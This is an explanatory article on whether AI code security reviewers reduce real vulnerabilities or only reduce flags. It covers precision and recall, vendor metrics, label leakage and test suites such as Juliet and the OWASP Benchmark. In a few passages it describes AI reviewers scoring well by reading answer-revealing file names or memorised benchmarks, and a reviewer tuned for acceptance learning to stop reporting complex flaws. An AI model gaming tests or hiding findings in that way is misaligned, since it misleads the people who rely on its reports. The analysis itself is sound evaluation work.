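# Measuring whether AI code security reviewers reduce vulnerabilities or only reduce flags

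## How AI security review works and what it counts

AI code security review uses language models to find security flaws in source code and to judge warnings from other security tools. It usually happens while a proposed code change waits for approval. The model runs inside a harness, ordinary software that selects code, calls the model, and filters and reports the results.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property of the software, such as by reading private data. A flag, also called an "alert" or "finding" by researchers and vendors, is any warning that a tool shows about a piece of code, whether or not the warning is correct. Vendors of AI review promise fewer flags, and flags are easy to count. The number of flags falls when the code gets safer, but also when the tool stops reporting false alarms or real vulnerabilities.

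### Static analysers and their false alarms

A static analyser, also called a static application security testing (SAST) tool, is a program that searches source code for flaws without running it. Each of its rules checks for one type of weakness. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue, assigns these types numbers. For example, SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, is CWE-89. Code can contain a weakness that attackers cannot exploit.

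Many of these weaknesses occur when text from outside the program, such as a form field, arrives unchecked at an operation where it can do damage. The entry point is called the source, and the dangerous operation is called the sink. On the way, the text may pass through a sanitiser, which is code that makes it harmless. In the example in Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, the source is a function that returns user input and the sink is a function that outputs HTML. The analyser flags the route that outputs the input raw, but not the route that sanitises it first.

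An analyser finds such routes by building a graph of how values may move through the program. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, part of the manual for the analyser CodeQL, describes a graph whose nodes are the expressions that carry values at run time and whose edges show how values may pass between them. Ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. Taint tracking also follows values derived from it, so if x is untrusted, y is also untrusted after y = x + 1.

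This graph is hard to draw exactly. Source code for libraries may be missing, the targets of some function calls are known only at run time, and two variables can point to the same memory, so that a write through one changes the other. A more precise analysis of millions of lines would also take too long. *ZeroFalse* (2025), a paper on filtering false alarms, explains that designers of analysers mostly err on the side of caution and treat a doubtful path as a possible one.

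*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a false positive in a small Java program. The program stores a value from a web request in a table under one key and a fixed, harmless text under another. It then fetches the harmless text and puts it into a system command. No attacker can influence that command, but CodeQL and Semgrep both flag it because they don't distinguish between the two keys and treat anything read from the table as untrusted.

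False alarms take up reviewers' time. Du, Feng and colleagues collected 433 alarms that an in-house analyser had raised on the advertising software of the Chinese company Tencent (*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, 2026). Tencent's reviewers had judged 328 of them false. At 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, inspecting the false ones took about 55 to 110 hours. The alarms concerned three common kinds of bug, such as division by zero, and not all such bugs are security flaws. Analysers also miss many real bugs (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026), so a long list of flags doesn't show that an analyser has found every bug.

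### The pull request

Most AI reviewers work on pull requests, which are proposals to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work) into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a programmer creates a branch, commits changes to it, and opens the pull request. Colleagues then discuss the changes line by line, and someone merges them once the required reviews and automated checks have passed. Reviewers mainly look at the diff, the list of added and removed lines.

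The diff often doesn't contain enough information to judge a change, since a new line may be dangerous only because of how an untouched file uses it. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each AI reviewer the diff, the commit message, and a copy of the whole repository. The reviewer returns a list of findings, which may be empty.

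### AI that finds flaws

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review is a fairly simple example of an AI reviewer, meaning a language model with its harness that reads code and reports security flaws. It starts when someone opens a pull request. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the tool's documentation, describes the steps that follow:

1. The model reads the diff. It analyses only files that the pull request changes.
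2. It examines the changes in context, to work out their purpose and what they could mean for security.
3. It writes up each suspected flaw with an explanation, a severity rating and advice on repair.
4. A filter discards likely false alarms, along with several whole categories that Anthropic considers low in impact or prone to false alarms, among them denial of service and open redirects.
5. The harness posts the remaining findings as comments on the relevant lines, and outputs their total as "findings-count".

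According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, the product begins with a threat model, which describes where attackers could enter the system, which parts trust which, and where the sensitive data sits. The customer can edit this description. Codex Security then scans either the full repository or individual commits. When it finds a possible vulnerability, it tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it, then proposes a patch for a person to review. A successful reproduction is much better evidence than a model's assessment, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the flaw may not exist or the test environment may lack something the attack needs.

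Anthropic's newer product, Claude Security, has a similar design. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, it scans the whole codebase in depth, later scans changes according to their risk, and puts every finding through an adversarial check before the team sees it. Smith (2026) reported in December, in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, that the product now also runs inside the pull request workflow.

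GitHub's Copilot code review covers security as one concern among several. By default it reviews a pull request only when someone assigns it, but an organisation can make reviews automatic. It gathers context from the repository and skips certain files, including logs and the files that list a project's dependencies. It then posts comments, often with a suggested fix, and an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. That assessment does not count towards the approvals a project requires unless the project turns on a setting, still in preview, that lets it count. GitHub warns that Copilot may miss problems and advises adding a human review.

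### AI that filters another tool's flags

An alert filter is an AI system that reviews another tool's flags and dismisses those it classifies as false alarms. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software, offers one alongside its static analyser. Maring and Qian describe how it works in *Using LLMs to filter out false positives from static code analysis*. After the analyser scans the code and raises flags, a model reads the code around each eligible flag, labels the flag a likely true or likely false positive, and adds a short explanation. Users can hide the likely false positives with one click, or open them and correct the classification.

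According to Datadog's *AI-Enhanced Static Code Analysis*, the filter assesses only flags from security rules in the company's default rule sets, not flags from rules that customers wrote. For injection flaws, a further layer of the filter also reads other files. In *Reduce SAST false positives with agentic evaluation and Bits Memories*, Maring gives the example of a function that fetches any web address it receives. Viewed alone, the function looks vulnerable because an attacker could make the server contact an internal machine, so the filter looks up the function's callers. The flag is probably false if every reachable caller first checks the address against a list of permitted ones, but it is real if even one skips the check.

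Maring and Qian report that such a filter is hard to tune. The prompts best at recognising real vulnerabilities let more false alarms through, while those best at removing false alarms risked dismissing real issues. Datadog chose a setting in between.

The two jobs overlap in practice. Claude Code Security Review and Codex Security both filter their own preliminary findings, and Datadog also sells a scanner in which one model proposes vulnerabilities and another confirms or dismisses them. But a reviewer that reads code, unlike an alert filter, can find a vulnerability that nobody has flagged, which is the one difference that matters for measurement.

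### Four outcomes and four measures

Suppose a program has 1,040 functions, of which 40 are vulnerable and 1,000 harmless, and a static analyser flags 130 of them. Every function falls into one of four groups:

| | Vulnerable function | Harmless function |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | True positive (TP): 30 | False positive (FP): 100 |
| No flag | False negative (FN): 10 | True negative (TN): 900 |

Three of the usual measures follow from this table.

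- Precision, the share of flags that are real vulnerabilities: TP / (TP + FP) = 30 / 130 = 23%.
- Recall, the share of the vulnerabilities present that the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 30 / 40 = 75%.
- False positive rate, the share of harmless functions that the tool flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 100 / 1,000 = 10%.

If an alert filter then dismisses 90 of the 100 wrong flags and 3 of the 30 correct ones, the list shrinks from 130 flags to 37, precision rises from 23% to 73%, and the false positive rate drops from 10% to 1%. True-positive retention, the share of correct flags that the filter keeps, is 27 / 30 = 90%. Recall for the analyser and filter together is the analyser's recall times the filter's retention, 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5%. Since retention cannot exceed 100%, a filter cannot raise recall. The program still has 40 vulnerable functions because nobody has changed any code.

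People use the term "false positive rate" for both the share of harmless code that gets flagged and the share of flags that are false. In the example, 10% of harmless functions get a flag, but 77% of the flags are false. Du and colleagues' figure for Tencent, about 76%, is a share of flags. Xiong and Zhang's figure for four analysers on a standard test suite, over 92%, is the share of harmless test programs that at least one analyser flagged, so the two figures are not comparable.

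The formulas also assume that someone knows which functions are vulnerable. These labels, called the ground truth, are incomplete for real software, so the bottom row of the table, and therefore recall, is mostly unknown. The top row is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues note that a finding that matches no known vulnerability is not necessarily a false positive, because their reference lists do not cover every vulnerability in a change.

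### From flaw to harm

A vulnerability has to get past several steps before it hurts anyone, and the figures that vendors and researchers publish belong to different steps.

| Step | What happens | Common counts |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | A person or a coding agent writes the flaw | Flaws in a prepared test; unknown elsewhere |
| Examined | The reviewer reads the code that holds it | Commits scanned, pull requests reviewed |
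| Diagnosed | The reviewer identifies the actual flaw | Recall on known vulnerabilities |
| Shown | A flag reaches a person | Findings, comments per review, drop in flags |
| Accepted | The person agrees with the flag | Thumbs-up reactions, reasons for closing a comment |
| Fixed | Someone changes the code and removes the flaw | Issues resolved before merge, patches merged |
| Shipped | The flaw gets through to released software | Vulnerabilities that people find after release |
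| Exploited | An attacker uses it | Confirmed attacks |

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the product's launch announcement, mixes several of these. The 1.2 million commits scanned in 30 days are a count of code examined. The 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings are flags shown, roughly one for every hundred commits. The 84% cut in "noise" on one set of repositories is also a measure of flags shown. The announcement gives no separate figure for diagnosis. Yang and colleagues measure diagnosis strictly, crediting a reviewer only if it explains the root cause of the known vulnerability, so a warning on the right line for the wrong reason counts as a miss.

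GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports an average of 5.1 comments per review and no comments in 29% of reviews. Both figures describe what Copilot shows users, and they cover all kinds of bugs, not just vulnerabilities. GitHub also tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which measure acceptance, and whether programmers resolve the issues before merging, which is closer to counting fixes. Since August 2026, users who close a Copilot comment can choose "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason (GitHub, 2026). A comment marked "Won't fix" may have correctly identified a vulnerability that then ships. "Addressed" records only the user's belief that the problem is gone, since no one has to test the repair.

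A CVE is a public identifier given to a disclosed vulnerability. OpenAI's announcement lists fourteen that resulted from Codex Security's scans of open-source projects. Each CVE represents a flaw that got past whatever review the project had and that someone later found and reported. A project's CVE count can therefore rise because its code got worse or because people searched it harder.

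## Why fewer flags do not show fewer vulnerabilities

A figure such as OpenAI's 84% cut in "noise" makes it tempting to reason like this:

1. The reviewer shows fewer flags than before.
2. A larger share of the flags it shows are real vulnerabilities, so its precision has risen.
3. Therefore the flags that disappeared were false alarms.
4. Therefore the code is safer.

Anyone can check the first premise by counting, if the amount of code and the tool's settings stayed the same. The second is harder to check because someone has to judge which flags are real. Even if both premises are true, neither step 3 nor step 4 follows.

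### What goes into a flag count

Suppose a reviewer examines N code changes, of which V are vulnerable, and raises at most one flag per change. By the definition of recall (R), it flags R × V of the vulnerable changes. By the definition of the false positive rate (q), it flags q × (N − V) of the harmless ones. So:

flags = R × V + q × (N − V)

A team knows N and can count the flags. It doesn't know R, V or q, and one equation cannot fix three unknowns.

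Suppose 100 of 10,000 code changes are vulnerable. At first, the reviewer flags 80 of the vulnerable changes (80% recall) and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones (a 5% false positive rate). The team might then switch to tool X, which removes most of the false alarms, or to tool Y, which has a much stricter threshold for showing flags. In case Z, programmers start writing safer code, so only 50 changes are vulnerable, and the reviewer also raises fewer false alarms.

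| | Vulnerable changes | True flags | False flags | All flags | Precision | Vulnerable changes unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 80 | 495 | 575 | 14% | 20 |
| Tool X | 100 | 80 | 50 | 130 | 62% | 20 |
| Tool Y | 100 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 75% | 70 |
| Case Z | 50 | 40 | 90 | 130 | 31% | 10 |

Flags fell and precision rose in all three cases. Y has the fewest flags and the highest precision but leaves the most vulnerabilities unreported. Z is the safest and has the lowest precision.

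Step 3 fails for Y, because 50 of the 535 flags that disappeared were correct. Step 3 holds for X, but step 4 still doesn't follow, because the code has as many vulnerable changes as before and the reviewer misses the same 20. The code is safer only in case Z, which produces the same number of flags as X.

Knowing the precision as well isn't enough to determine the number of vulnerable changes. Multiplying the flag count by the precision gives the number of true flags, which equals R × V, but R and V are both unknown. The 40 true flags in case Z could be 80% of 50 vulnerable changes, with 10 unreported, or 10% of 400, with 360 unreported.

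A reviewer's precision also tends to fall as code gets safer. If the original reviewer had kept its recall of 80% and false positive rate of 5% while the number of vulnerable changes halved, it would have raised 40 true flags and about 498 false ones. The flag count would have dropped by only 6%, and precision would have fallen from 14% to 7%. When harmless changes outnumber vulnerable ones by a hundred to one, the flag count depends mostly on the false positive rate.

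Real tools can be more extreme versions of Y. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) compared several reviewers on a company's own review records: 345 programs in which developers had found security flaws and 337 that they had confirmed as harmless. CodeReviewer, a model trained on past code changes and reviews, had a precision of 100% and a recall of 0.28%, so it found about one flaw in the whole set. The static analyser CppCheck had a precision of 94% and a recall of 8%, though it supports only C and C++ and nearly half the programs were in other languages. The system the paper is named after had the lowest precision of the three, 75%, and found 63% of the flaws.

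### Counting a flag as real when programmers act on it

Checking the second premise requires labels, and expert labels are slow and expensive to get. Many teams therefore infer labels from programmers' behaviour. They count a flag as real if the programmer fixes what it points to, and as a false alarm if the programmer ignores it.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes the version of this idea that Google uses. Google calls a flag an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it. A flag that correctly reports a fault is therefore an effective false positive if the developer doesn't understand it and moves on, while a mistaken flag is not one if the developer changes the code anyway, say to make it more readable. Google gives the example of a check that flags Java code calling "contains" on a hash table, because the method searches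 the table's values and the programmer may have meant to search its keys. A programmer who did want to search the values may still switch to the more explicit "containsValue", and the flag then counts as a success.

The rationale is that developers decide whether a tool gets used. Google learned this from FindBugs, a static analyser for Java. In 2006 it put the nightly results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week going through the flags. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. FindBugs's precision that week was 44% if a bug report counts as confirmation, and 16% if only a fix does. In a third attempt, Google posted the flags as comments in code review. It dropped this approach in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made users lose confidence in the tool.

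Google now allows up to 10% effective false positives from checks that run during code review. The article's first author admits choosing this limit "somewhat arbitrarily". Each flag comes with "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons. The team that runs the platform compares the clicks and disables any analyser whose ratio goes above 10% until its owners improve it.

In one case from the same article, the clicks measured users' opinion of a check, not its accuracy. The check warned programmers who passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone clicked "Not useful" and explained that the check had miscounted. The check was right every time, because the function accepts only the placeholder %s and the programmer had used a different one. The team reworded the message to say so, and the complaints stopped, though the check still detected the same errors. The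 new message was an improvement, since programmers are more likely to fix a fault they understand. But a vulnerability is just as open to attack when the programmer misunderstands it, so a metric that counts it as a false positive can't be used to count vulnerabilities.

*Predicting Accurate and Actionable Static Analysis Warnings*, by Ruthruff, Penix and colleagues in collaboration with Google, separates spurious flags from legitimate flags that nobody acts on. Vendors often do not make this distinction. Sonar, which sells the analyser SonarQube, reports an overall "false positive rate" of 3.2% for 2025, based on user feedback on more than 137 million issues. This rate is a share of the flags that users gave feedback on, so it depends on the users being right and cannot include any flaw that SonarQube missed.

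### The "golden features"

Researchers have used the same shortcut to label data on a large scale, and one line of work shows how badly it can go wrong. In that work, researchers tried to predict which FindBugs flags were "actionable", meaning programmers would act on them, so that a tool could hide the rest. The flags covered bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws.

In 2018, Wang, Wang and Wang, in *Is There A “Golden” Feature Set for Static Warning Identification*, collected 116 features that earlier studies had used for such predictions, such as the age of the file and the type of the flag. They labelled flags in 12 Java projects with a simple rule. If a flag was gone from a later version of the project, it was actionable. If it was still there at the end of the period, which ran to about two years after the versions under study, it was not. If the whole file had gone, they discarded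 the flag. They found 23 features that helped in most of the versions they examined, and called these the golden set. With them, a classifier reached a median AUC of 0.79 on one group of projects and 0.82 on another. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random actionable flag above a random unactionable one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.)

Later results were even better. *Learning to Recognize Actionable Static Code Warnings (is Intrinsically Easy)* (2020) reported that many learning algorithms could pick out the 5,675 actionable flags among 31,058 with "remarkable ease", and concluded that the task was inherently easy. The best scores in this research reached 98% precision and 96% recall.

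*Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (Kang, Aw and Lo, 2022) examines why the features worked so well. It reproduces the result, with an average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.88, then analyzes which features drove the predictions and finds that the labels had leaked into five of them. One was the "warning context" of a file, which is the number of actionable flags in the file minus the number of false alarms, divided by all flags in the file. The program that computed it took those labels from the future version of the project and included the flag whose label the classifier had to predict. In a file with only one flag, the feature was therefore +1 if that flag was actionable and −1 if it wasn't.

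Kang and colleagues found the second fault by trying simpler and simpler classifiers. One that just copied the label of the most similar training example did suspiciously well, because FindBugs repeats a flag in every version until the code changes. Most of the test flags were therefore also in the training data, with the same labels. After they removed the repeats, 2,615 of the 15,695 test flags remained.

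| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All golden features, original data | 0.88 |
| The five leaked features alone | 0.83 |
| Copying the label of a training flag with the same class name and bug pattern | 0.75 |
| Golden features without the five leaked ones | 0.38 |
| Golden features without the leaked ones or the repeated flags | 0.31 |

The AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.59. When Kang and colleagues rebuilt the leaked features using only information available at the time, F1 recovered to 0.38, below the 0.43 achieved by labeling every flag actionable.

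Those two faults are mistakes in one dataset that a careful team can avoid. The labels also have a more fundamental problem. Two of the researchers examined 1,357 flags that had disappeared and looked for signs that someone had fixed the problem. They judged 660 actionable and 176 false alarms, and could not tell for another 520. In one of the unclear cases, FindBugs had recommended a more efficient way to create a number object, and a programmer removed the flagged line while changing what that part of the program did.

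The labels also depended on how much later the researchers checked. When the gap between the test version and the later one grew from two years to four, the share of flags in the database project Derby that counted as actionable rose from 10% to 66%, and the classifier's F1 on that project rose from 0.06 to 0.72. A flag that stays open is also not necessarily false. In 11 projects whose developers keep a list of FindBugs flags to suppress, the list covered a median of 18% of the open flags, and probably nobody had looked at most of the others.

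The rule does no better in other settings. In *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2025), three experienced C programmers reviewed 200 flags from the analysers Infer and Flawfinder that the rule had labelled actionable, and found that only 39 were real bugs. One false flag warned that a pointer might be null, although the code already checked for that. The flag disappeared when someone reorganised the data structure for unrelated reasons.

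Xue and colleagues then tightened the rule, also requiring the commit message and the code change to match the kind of bug reported. Only 287 of the 1,889 "actionable" flags passed, and in a sample of 200 of those, 159 were real bugs. If both samples are representative, the full set held roughly 370 real bugs and the stricter set about 230. The stricter rule would then exclude more than a third of the real bugs, though samples of this size make that a rough estimate. Tool Y makes the same tradeoff between accurate flags and missed bugs.

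Kang's team and the team behind the 2020 paper worked together on *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (Yedida, Kang and colleagues, 2022), which reports a median AUC of 0.92 on 768 flags with hand-checked labels. The prediction may therefore be feasible after all. However, the paper suggests that the flags it calls actionable might be more precisely described as the ones programmers "choose to actually notice".

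### Acceptance as a target

Makers of AI reviewers also track programmers' reactions, such as accepted comments, resolved threads and thumbs-up clicks. These measures become less informative once a maker tunes the tool to raise them, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

The easiest way to raise acceptance is to comment on things that are easy to accept. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 AI review comments in 341 Python projects on GitHub. They counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its thread that way, and used a language model to sort the comments by subject. Dividing their count of resolved comments about functional defects (missing or wrongly implemented functions) by each tool's total gives the last column here:

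| Reviewer | Comments | Marked resolved | Resolved comments on functional defects, per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 13 |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 59 |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 49 |

Copilot has the highest resolution rate but by far the fewest resolved defects per comment, because most of its resolved comments were about things like documentation and alternative ways to write the code. Ranking tools by resolution rate can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the defects they help remove. This isn't evidence that GitHub tuned Copilot to score well, and the resolved defects may include few vulnerabilities.

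The best predictor of resolution was a ready-made code suggestion, and programmers were less likely to act on long and complex comments. But a security flaw that spans several files may need a long explanation and have no one-line fix, so a reviewer optimised for resolution would learn not to report such flaws.

An unresolved thread is also a poor sign of a false alarm. Cynthia and colleagues read the replies to 470 unresolved comments and found that the suggestion was incorrect in only 67 cases. In 114 cases, the programmer had accepted the advice without closing the thread. Other programmers had postponed the work or considered the problem an acceptable trade-off.

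Researchers can look at the code instead of the review thread. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counts a suggestion as adopted only if the committed code resembles the suggested code more than it resembles the original. This test is harder to satisfy by clicking a button, but it measures textual similarity, so a programmer who fixes a vulnerability in a different way may count as having rejected the suggestion.

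A change to the lines a reviewer commented on also doesn't show that the problem is gone. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) built artificial revision histories of small Python programs, with tests that could tell whether each problem was still present. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once its lines had changed was wrong in nearly three quarters of the cases where the problem remained. Alenezi designed the histories to include partial repairs and relapses, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the rule would be wrong in real projects.

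All these measures also leave out missed flaws, because developers can only accept or reject comments that appear. The company behind *iCodeReviewer* tried its system for a week in two production lines. In one of them, developers accepted 84% of the comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java, up from about 49% and 39% with the previous tool. On the labelled programs, the system had missed 37% of the flaws. A version that missed twice as many could have had the same acceptance rate, or a higher one if it had reported only its most obvious findings.

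A limit on false alarms can unintentionally reduce flags without reducing vulnerabilities. Google lets a check stop a program from compiling only if the check produces no effective false positives. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* acknowledges that this rule excludes many serious problems because no check can detect them reliably enough. For checks that run during code review, the limit is 10%. The owner of an analyser that exceeds it can make the analyser more accurate or explain its findings better, but can also delete its noisiest parts. If those parts were also finding real flaws, the analyser meets the limit but those flaws go unreported.

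The best argument for these metrics is that warnings don't help if people ignore them. Google's history with FindBugs supports this, and so do the hours that Tencent's reviewers spent on false alarms. Du and colleagues tested AI filters on Tencent's alarms. The best ones, which combine a language model with static analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs. Every AI method they tried cost at most 12 cents per alarm.

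So a filter can make software safer if it leads programmers to repair more of the flagged vulnerabilities. Suppose that programmers faced with the original 575 flags lose patience and repair only 40 of the 80 vulnerabilities among them. The 40 they leave and the 20 that the reviewer missed make 60 that remain in the code. If they trust tool X enough to repair 72 of the same 80, only 28 remain, although X detects nothing new. Even Y would be an improvement if programmers repaired all 30 of the vulnerabilities it shows and would have repaired fewer than 30 of the 80 in the original list.

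These repair rates are invented, but step 4 of the argument depends on the real ones. To show that its shorter list made the code safer, a team needs to know how many true flags the filter dismissed and how many vulnerabilities programmers repaired before and after the filter was added. Google's engineers recommend measuring success by the number of defects corrected, not the number shown to developers. That measure would count at most 30 repairs for tool Y, but it would not reveal the 70 vulnerabilities that Y never reported.

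## Test suites with planted flaws: Juliet, the OWASP Benchmark and injected bugs

Recall on real code is mostly unknown, but the makers of artificial test suites know where every flaw is because they write the flaws themselves. They label every program as flawed or harmless, so anyone can calculate a tool's recall and false positive rate on the suite.

The drawback is that such programs differ from real software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run six exercises, called Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATE), in which toolmakers try their analysers on programs that NIST supplies. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, explain that a good test suite needs realistic code, known flaws, and enough flaws for statistics. The usual kinds of test material each lack one of these:

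| Test material | Realistic code | Known flaws | Enough flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production software | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publicly reported vulnerabilities in one program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Synthetic programs | No | Yes | Yes |

The first exercise, in 2008, used production software, and NIST found the results hard to analyse without knowing where the flaws were. In the second, its analysts checked 30 warnings from each tool's report, which can indicate precision but not recall. By the fifth exercise, NIST was using all three kinds of material, as *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* describes.

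### Juliet

The synthetic programs came from Juliet, a suite built by the Center for Assured Software at the US National Security Agency. Boland and Black's *The Juliet 1.1 C/C++ and Java Test Suite* describes a version with over 81,000 programs that cover 181 CWE entries. Each program is a page or two of source code with one specific flaw, and most also include similar code without the flaw.

Nobody could write that many programs by hand, so the centre generated them from templates. One of the cases in NIST's *Juliet C/C++ 1.3.1 with extra support* concerns a buffer over-read, in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory. Its description lists the parts that the template combines:

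- The bad source sets up a small buffer.
- The good source sets up a large one.
- The sink copies data with the C function memcpy.
- The flow variant determines how the program gets from source to sink. Here, the value of a global variable controls the path.

The flawed version connects the bad source to the sink, and the repaired version connects the good source to the same sink. Other flow variants make the connection harder to follow, for example by passing the data between functions in different files. Combining a few sources, sinks and variants therefore produces thousands of programs.

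The repaired version is a paired control that tests whether a tool can tell a flaw from its repair. SATE measures this with the discrimination rate, the share of flaws that a tool flags without also flagging the repaired version. A tool that flags everything has 100% recall and 50% precision on such pairs, but a discrimination rate of zero. One analyser in the sixth exercise came close to flagging everything on DSpace, a real program for running document archives, where it flagged all 30 flaws of the type under test and 26 of the 30 repairs.

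Even planted flaws can have wrong labels. NIST reports that the centre removed several weakness types, including the use of insufficiently random values, from the Java part of Juliet 1.2 after a quality review found their test cases invalid. Version 1.3.1 of the C/C++ part updates 28 of about 64,000 cases after a user reported problems.

### The OWASP Benchmark

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes the OWASP Benchmark, the test suite researchers most often use for Java web code. Xiong and Zhang used version 1.2, which has 2,740 small web programs, 1,415 of them vulnerable and 1,325 harmless. The programs cover eleven weakness types. The largest groups are SQL injection (504 programs), weak random numbers (493) and cross-site scripting (455), in which an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script.

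The program with the two table keys, described earlier as an example of a false positive, is BenchmarkTest00171 in this suite. Its label is "harmless" because the system command always receives the fixed text stored under keyA. If the program read keyB instead, the attacker's text would reach the command. To get the label right, a tool has to track each key of the table (a Java map) separately.

BenchmarkTest00205, which *ZeroFalse* analyzes, uses a variation of the same trick. It puts a safe string, the attacker's string and another safe string into a list, deletes the first item, and reads the second of the two that remain. That item is safe, but CodeQL reports an SQL injection.

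Xiong and Zhang ran four analysers on the suite with their default rules. The last column, added here, is recall minus the false positive rate. A tool that flagged programs at random would score about zero, however many it flagged.

| Analyser | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 60.3% | 97.0% | 68.2% | 28.8 points |
| Semgrep | 56.3% | 90.4% | 74.8% | 15.6 points |
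| SonarQube | 51.9% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 1.0 point |
| Joern | 54.7% | 8.2% | 7.2% | 1.0 point |

SonarQube flagged about 2,600 of the programs and Joern about 210. A team that switched from SonarQube to Joern would get 92% fewer flags and slightly higher precision, but it would lose more than 1,200 correct flags. Neither analyser separated vulnerable from harmless programs much better than chance. Joern's result probably reflects its small set of default Java rules more than the quality of its analysis.

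Xiong and Zhang also used a loose scoring rule. They counted a program as flagged if an analyser raised any alert in its test code, so by their description an alert about an unrelated weakness would count too. This can inflate both recall and the false positive rate, and may explain part of SonarQube's result.

The totals also depend on the mix of weaknesses. CodeQL flagged almost every harmless program in two categories, weak cryptography and weak random numbers. Those 391 programs account for about 43% of its 904 false positives. Without these two categories, its false positive rate would be about 55% instead of 68%.

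Agreement between analysers also doesn't show that a flag is right. Of the 1,325 harmless programs, CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube all flagged the same 710, and at least one of the four analysers flagged 1,303. The tools all tend to treat doubtful paths as possible, so they make many of the same mistakes.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Test cases generated from templates are repetitive, and their text can reveal the answer. A copy of Juliet on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, *juliet test suite c 1 3*, includes a file whose name begins with "CWE78_OS_Command_Injection". Its opening comment includes the words "TEMPLATE GENERATED TESTCASE FILE" and describes the bad source, the good source and the sink. The flawed function in such a file is called "bad". An AI reviewer given these files unaltered can score well by reading the names and comments.

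The OWASP Benchmark also contains hints about the right answers. In one program that Xiong and Zhang examined, a model given only the test file treated a value as user input. An AI agent with access to the other files opened a helper class and found that the value was a constant, in a function explicitly marked as a safe source. Checking the helper was good practice, and the constant was enough to settle the question, but real code rarely has labels showing which sources are safe.

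Wagner, Müller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models* that the OWASP programs may be in models' training data, and testers can't remove what a model has learned as easily as they can strip comments or rename functions. The best models they tried as alert filters removed about 62.5% of the false alarms on the benchmark without losing a real weakness, but the best result on a real project was 33.85%. Memorisation could explain the drop, but so could harder code, since the project also involved other languages and more analysers. Scores don't always fall on real alerts. In *ZeroFalse*, GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.955 on them, higher than any model's score on the benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.910 on the benchmark to 0.372.

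Toolmakers can exploit repetition in a test suite without a language model. For example, they could write a rule for maps with two keys, which would raise their tool's score without improving its performance on any other code.

A second problem is that about half of the programs are vulnerable. A tool that flags every program in the OWASP Benchmark has a precision of 51.6%, almost the same as SonarQube's. If CodeQL kept its recall and false positive rate on code in which one file in a hundred is vulnerable, its precision would fall from 60% to about 1.4%. Its actual precision on such code would probably be higher, because most harmless files in ordinary software are easier to judge than a program built to look vulnerable. Xiong and Zhang had 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects checked, mostly by one annotator, and 19 were correct, a precision of 38%.

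The labels also mark weaknesses, which aren't always exploitable. Code elsewhere in a system may block the attack, or the weak operation may protect nothing of value. For example, a predictable random number is dangerous in a password-reset link but harmless in an animation. A one-page program has no surrounding system that would show whether a weakness is exploitable. A reviewer that reports only exploitable flaws may therefore lose points for omitting a labelled weakness, even when omitting it would be right in a real product.

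### Bugs injected into real programs

A possible compromise is to plant flaws in production software, which keeps most of the code realistic and provides many known flaws. Early attempts were crude. For STONESOUP, a US intelligence research programme, developers made 7,770 test cases by inserting small flawed snippets into 16 open-source programs. The snippets were unrelated to what the surrounding code did, so they didn't resemble programmers' mistakes.

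LAVA (large-scale automated vulnerability addition) inserts bugs that the program's own input can trigger. It runs the program and tracks where each part of the input goes. It then looks for input data that doesn't affect which path the program takes, and for a later operation, the attack point, where that data could cause harm. It adds code that carries the data to the attack point and triggers a bug for a very small share of possible inputs. LAVA can make thousands of bugs in minutes, each with an input that triggers it and so proves it is real.

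Delaitre and colleagues consider LAVA well suited to testing fuzzers, which look for crashes by running a program on huge numbers of inputs. They see a drawback in using it to test static analysers, because the code it adds changes the flow of data in a somewhat unrealistic way. EvilCoder, another injector, weakens or removes existing security checks between an input and a dangerous operation, which is closer to a mistake a programmer might make. But it doesn't supply inputs that trigger its bugs, so some of them may not be real bugs. It also uses static analysis to choose where to inject them, which may favour the tools being tested.

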